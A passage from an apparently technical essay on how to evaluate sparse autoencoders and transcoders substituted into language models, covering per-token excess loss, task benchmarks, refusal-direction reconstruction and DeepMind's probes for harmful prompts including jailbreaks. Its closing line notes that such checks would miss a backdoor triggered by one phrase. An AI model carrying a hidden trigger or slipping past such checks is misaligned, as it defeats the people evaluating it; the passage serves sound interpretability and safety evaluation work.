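4. Next to the mean, give the median, the 99th percentile and the share of the total damage that falls on the worst 1% of tokens. The total should include only increases in loss, because gains elsewhere could otherwise push the share above 100%.
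5. Give the mean of the absolute differences as well as the mean of the signed ones.

An illustrative model has a loss of 2.0 nats. A substitute raises the loss to 2.2 and zero ablation raises it to 13, so the substitute scores 98.2%. The table shows two ways the 0.2-nat increase could arise. In the first, every token's loss rises by 0.2 nats. In the second, the loss rises by 5 nats on 2% of tokens, 0.4 on 18% and 0.035 on the other 80%.

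| Excess loss (illustrative) | Even damage | Uneven damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 nats | 0.2 nats |
| Median | 0.2 nats | 0.035 nats |
| 99th percentile | 0.2 nats | 5 nats |
| Share of damage on the worst 1% of tokens | 1% | 25% |

In the second case, the model predicts a typical token almost as well as before, but on one token in 50 the probability of the correct token falls to less than a hundredth of what it was.

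The absolute differences matter because gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) defines the gap on an example z as

gap(z) = |ℓ(M; z) − ℓ(S∘M; z)|

where ℓ is the loss, M is the intact model and S∘M is the same model with an SAE inserted. The paper then averages this gap over all examples. If a report gives both the signed mean s and the absolute mean a, readers can separate the harm from the gains:

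average increase = (a + s)/2 and average decrease = (a − s)/2

Reporting both the signed and the absolute mean change in loss would help with results like those in *ScopeSAE* (2026), where an SAE with k = 64 scored 103%. The paper calls this the "reconstruction-better-than-original effect" and describes it as apparently unreported until then, although one of the Gemma-7B SAEs from 2024 scored 121%. An SAE can score above 100% and still do a lot of damage. If the signed mean were −0.03 nats and the absolute mean 0.25, increases in loss would average 0.11 nats over all tokens and decreases would average 0.14.

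Because some of the absolute difference is due to chance, a report can also give the KL divergence at each token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) evaluates replacement models by their KL divergence and by top-1 accuracy, which considers only the model's top prediction. It separates these from measures of how closely the substitute's output matches the MLP's.

The choice of summary statistic matters for KL divergence too. EleutherAI ran Gemma 2 9B on only those active SAE features that a second model had recognised from their written descriptions. When the second model missed some of the most active features, the divergence could exceed 10 nats. Because of this spread, the researchers reported the median and interquartile range over 1,000 prompts. Those figures describe an ordinary prompt well, but they leave out the worst failures, which a 99th percentile would have helped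 to show.

Estimating percentiles requires enough text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* bases each model's excess loss on about 18,000 predictions, so the worst 1% would be about 180 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues use 3,200 passages of 128 tokens, so their worst 1% would be about 4,100. Either sample is large enough for a rough estimate of the 99th percentile, although errors within a passage tend to occur together, so its tokens provide less information than the same number of independent ones. However, 128-token passages can't reveal damage to predictions that depend on something 1,000 tokens earlier.

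### Grouping tokens by what a small model can predict

A large excess loss on a few tokens is more worrying if those tokens require the abilities that distinguish the model from a weaker one. To check this, researchers can run a small model with the same tokenizer on the same text. Earlier the small model served as a baseline for the average loss, but here it sorts the tokens. For each token, the small-model gap is the small model's loss minus the intact model's loss. The share of the gap that the substitute recovers in a group of tokens is

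gap recovered = 1 − (mean excess loss in the group) / (mean small-model gap in the group)

Suppose the small model in the illustrative example has a loss of 2.4 nats, and the three groups of tokens also differ in how much better the full model does.

| Share of tokens | Small-model gap (nats) | Excess loss (nats) | Share of total gap | Share of total damage | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
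| 2% | 7 | 5 | 35% | 50% | 29% |
| 18% | 1 | 0.4 | 45% | 36% | 60% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.035 | 20% | 14% | 65% |
| All | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The substitute recovers 98.2% of the loss when measured against zero ablation, but only half of the full model's advantage over the small model. It does worst on the 2% of tokens where the two models differ most. On those tokens, the small model assigns the correct token about a thousandth of the probability that the full model does, a gap of 7 nats. The substitute loses 5 of those 7 nats, which accounts for half of the total damage.

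The ratio becomes unstable when the gap is close to zero, and it has no clear meaning when the small model is better. For such groups, the excess loss in nats is more informative.

Grouping tokens by their observed losses also has a statistical problem. Both the gap and the excess loss subtract the intact model's loss, so both go up when that model happens to favour the token that comes next, even if it has no real advantage.

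Suppose two continuations, A and B, are equally likely. The intact model gives A 60% and B 40%, and the small model gives A 40% and B 60%, so the two predict equally well. The substitute gives each 50%, which is correct.

| What comes next | Small-model gap (nats) | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| B | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| Average | 0 | −0.02 |

A researcher who selects the tokens with a large gap will get the cases where A came next. In those cases the substitute seems to lose 45% of the full model's advantage, although the full model has no advantage there and the substitute is the best of the three models.

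Researchers can avoid this by defining the groups without looking at the losses they will report. They could use one half of the text to find the kinds of token with a large gap, such as names that last appeared hundreds of tokens earlier, and then measure the excess loss on those kinds in the other half. They could also group tokens by the KL divergence between the full and small models, which is the same whether A or B comes next. Chance also partly determines which tokens fall in the "worst 1%" in the first report, so readers should treat its exact share with some caution.

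### Splitting the text by language and subject

The simplest way to group tokens is by type of text, which researchers can fix in advance. Lieberum and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's SAEs had the lowest excess loss on mathematics problems and the highest on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The Europarl result is consistent with the training text, which was mostly English.

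*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports loss recovered separately for a range of languages, using an SAE on the residual stream of Llama-3-8B. This is more informative than a single average, but zero ablation may raise the loss more in some languages than in others, so languages with equal scores could still have different excess losses.

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) addresses gaps in specialised subjects by leaving a trained SAE unchanged and adding a second one for a particular kind of text, such as chemistry, Russian or United Nations debates. Using both SAEs improved predictions on the specialised text and had a negligible effect on general text. A test on general text alone would have shown neither the original weakness nor the improvement.

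Safety research depends on behaviours that make up very little of most test sets. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which studies how safety behaviour and language identity are entangled inside models, checks its SAEs by measuring loss recovered on 500 English Wikipedia documents and 200 samples resembling the SAEs' training data. It reports high scores and concludes that the SAEs "preserve the model's predictive behavior across all layers". But only 1% of the training mixture was examples of misaligned behaviour. If the 200 samples had the same proportions, only about two of them were such examples. The scores are evidence that the SAEs preserve average prediction on this text, but only weak evidence that they preserve how a model refuses harmful requests in different languages.

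*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares two SAEs for a Gemma chat model, one trained on the base model and the other on the chat model. The two SAEs had similar losses and similar loss-recovered scores on ordinary text, where the intact model had a loss of 2.859 nats, and on the chat model's own replies, where it had a loss of 0.299. The researchers also used each SAE to reconstruct the refusal direction, a direction in the activations associated with refusing a request. The chat SAE's reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original direction, compared with 0.86 for the base SAE's.

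A cosine similarity of 0.86 means that even a perfectly scaled copy would miss about 26% of the direction's squared length, compared with 4% for 0.98. The paper doesn't consider the difference in loss important for its own method, which looks for features using the original activations. But the similar losses don't show whether the model still refuses after the substitution. Neither do the cosine similarities, which compare directions rather than refusal rates. Counting refusals with each SAE in place would test this directly.

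### Running tasks with the substitute in place

Such direct tests are rare. Anders (2024) argued in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should run SAE reconstructions on established benchmarks to find out which tasks they damage. He tested SAEs for each layer of GPT-2 small on benchmarks including LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that most studies evaluate SAEs on proxies such as cross-entropy loss and reconstruction error. Very few studies report a loss-recovered score together with accuracy on a task before and after the substitution.

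The clearest contrast between the two comes from LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model that answers questions about images. It represents an image as a series of tokens and processes them together with the text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the model's residual stream at five layers, from layer 8 to layer 24. Each SAE had about 32,000 features, with an average of 5 active per token. On held-out image captions, loss recovered against zero ablation was "fairly competitive" with published results for text-only models.

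The researchers then tested the model on three benchmarks of questions about images. Inserting an SAE at only the image tokens lowered accuracy slightly, but inserting it at all tokens lowered accuracy to near chance and left the model unable to give a coherent response. They think this probably happened because the SAEs learned mostly from captions with simple instructions, whereas the benchmarks used more complex multiple-choice questions. The loss test could not have revealed this problem because its text came from the same collection as the training data.

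Rajaram and colleagues take the good result for image tokens to mean that the SAEs capture visual features well. In a separate experiment, however, they set the residual stream to zero at every image token and asked the model to describe the image. Doing this in the early layers severely damaged the description, but after layer 12 it had almost no effect on coherence. By then the model seems to have moved the information it needs from the image tokens to the text tokens, so a substitute that carried no information might also have done well at layers 16, 20 and 24. This is not certain, because the experiment measured coherence rather than benchmark accuracy, but it shows why a task test needs a control run with the site ablated.

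*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) ran a narrower test, replacing the MLP at layer 10 of GPT-2 small with a transcoder on a task in which the model has to complete a range of years. If a sentence says that something lasted from 1732 to 17-something, the model should prefer endings above 32. The paper measured performance as the probability the model gave to valid endings minus the probability it gave to invalid ones. With the transcoder in place, the model kept most of its performance, but not all.

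The researchers also kept only the transcoder's most variable features and switched off the rest. A handful of features recovered most of the performance, while matching that result took many more MLP neurons. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, and improved when they removed only that feature. By testing on the task, they traced some of the damage to one feature, which they probably couldn't have done from an average over ordinary text.

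For knowledge, mathematics and code, work on model efficiency provides some of the most useful figures. *Continual LLM Upcycling* (2026) tests a crude simplification that keeps the strongest activations inside the MLPs and removes the rest, for a fourfold reduction. Like an SAE, this replaces activations with a sparse approximation, although nobody offers it as an explanation of the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two knowledge benchmarks, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and on LiveCodeBench, which tests programming.

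| Benchmark | Original model | Strongest activations only | Model trained to be sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.0 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.0 | 42.4 | 48.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 34.4 | 23.9 | 26.9 |

The simplified model gives 2% fewer correct answers than the original on MMLU, 15% fewer on MMLU-Pro and 31% fewer on LiveCodeBench. A researcher who ran only MMLU would conclude that almost nothing was missing. The last column shows a version trained further with sparse activations. It fully regained the original's score on MMLU and most of it on MMLU-Pro, but its programming score was still 7.5 points lower. If SAEs behave similarly, fine-tuning a model around one could restore some abilities much more than others.

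The three benchmarks differ in both difficulty and format, so the table cannot show which is responsible. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) provides some evidence that format matters. It studies a way of compressing a passage of text into vectors from which a model can regenerate it. The model writes out the passage token by token, and a small error early on can lead to a very different result because each token depends on the previous ones. On the multiple-choice benchmarks HellaSwag and ARC, the model only scores answers that are already written. Imperfectly regenerated passages hardly affected the accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, on these benchmarks. Compression itself did reduce accuracy, so multiple-choice tests can detect some kinds of damage, but a set of behaviour tests should also include tasks in which the model has to write something long.

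Task accuracy is also uninformative if the experiment puts back what the substitute left out, as Anthropic's circuit tracing did with its error terms. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does the same when it uses SAE features to find circuits in Gemma-2-2B. On the task prompts, the errors contained 6% of the variance at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. Restoring the errors makes sense for studying individual features, but good performance with them restored doesn't show whether the features alone would be enough.

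Few tests of this kind have covered in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) uses SAEs to trace how Gemma 1 2B learns in context, and identifies features that detect a task and others that carry it out. The paper studies only simple tasks that the model can represent with a single vector, which it describes as a subset of how people use in-context learning.

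### What DeepMind's probes could no longer find

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect prompts with harmful intent. Part of their experiment shows what an SAE's copy of the activations can lose, although they did not run the model with an SAE in place.

They trained one linear probe on the original activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's chat version and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries. The training data contained about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, and some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to trick a model into complying. Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks that the probes had not seen.

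The score, AUROC, is the probability that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes trained on the original activations scored 1.0 on test prompts similar to the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The table shows how much lower the scores were for probes trained on the reconstructions.

| SAE | Drop on similar prompts | Drop on unfamiliar prompts |
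|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The probe did worse on the Gemma Scope SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, and the drop was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe on the original activations put fewer than one pair in 1,000 in the wrong order, while the probe on the reconstructions got about one in 20 wrong. Someone who tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the SAE preserved almost all the information the probe used.

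Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent. That is the most natural reading, but a probe trained on reconstructions might also use different clues from one trained on the originals, and those clues might not carry over to new jailbreaks even if the reconstructions still contained better ones. In either case, the reconstructions were a worse basis than the originals for recognising harmful intent in new situations.

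Probes that used a few individual SAE features had a similar weakness. With around 20 features, they fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They suggest the SAE might lack the right features, or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses.

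The team cautioned that one failure could mean the task was badly suited to SAEs, and the features proved useful for checking the data. In an early version of the data, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Fixing such problems also helped the ordinary probes, so the comparison may slightly understate what SAEs contributed. This result, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to give SAE research a lower priority. They recommended that future work focus less on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the limitations that hold SAEs back on practical tasks. The team has not abandoned the tools, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presents a larger collection with more emphasis on chat models.

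### The costs of testing behaviours

Tests of behaviour need more data than an average loss, because each question is scored only as right or wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without a substitute. With the substitute, it gets 40 questions wrong that it previously got right, and 20 right that it previously got wrong. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.5 points. With only 100 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3. The net change in accuracy also understates the substitute's effect, which changed the outcome on 6% of questions. A report should give both the net change and the share of outcomes that changed, for the same reason that it should give both signed and absolute differences in loss.

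Detecting rare failures takes even more requests. If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests with the substitute in place, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, researchers would need to see no failures in about 30,000 requests. They would also have to write requests that differ in relevant ways, which gets harder as the number grows.

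A task can also fail to show a difference that other measures reveal. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares an SAE with a transcoder with an extra linear connection from input to output, both at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE explained 16.5% of the variance and raised the loss by 1.1%, while the transcoder explained 67.1% and raised it by 0.5%. Yet they performed nearly the same on a test of how well a few features can identify concepts, where the SAE scored 71.5% and the transcoder 70.6%.

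Researchers who choose the tasks after seeing the results can make a substitute look better or worse than it is. Fixing the list beforehand helps, but a long list can still produce false positives. If researchers test 50 behaviours at the usual 5% significance level, two or three on average will appear to have changed even if the substitute has no effect. They can repeat the apparent failures on new questions to see which are real.

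A list of behaviours to test will miss any that nobody thought to include. The per-token report can help find these because it covers the whole text. Researchers can read the passages around the worst tokens, look for something they have in common, and write a new test for it. They can also compare benchmark results by subject instead of only overall. One interpretability researcher recommends talking to the damaged model for a while to find out how it has become worse, which takes little effort and doesn't require a hypothesis. But all of these checks would miss a backdoor that responds to one particular phrase unless the phrase happened to come up.
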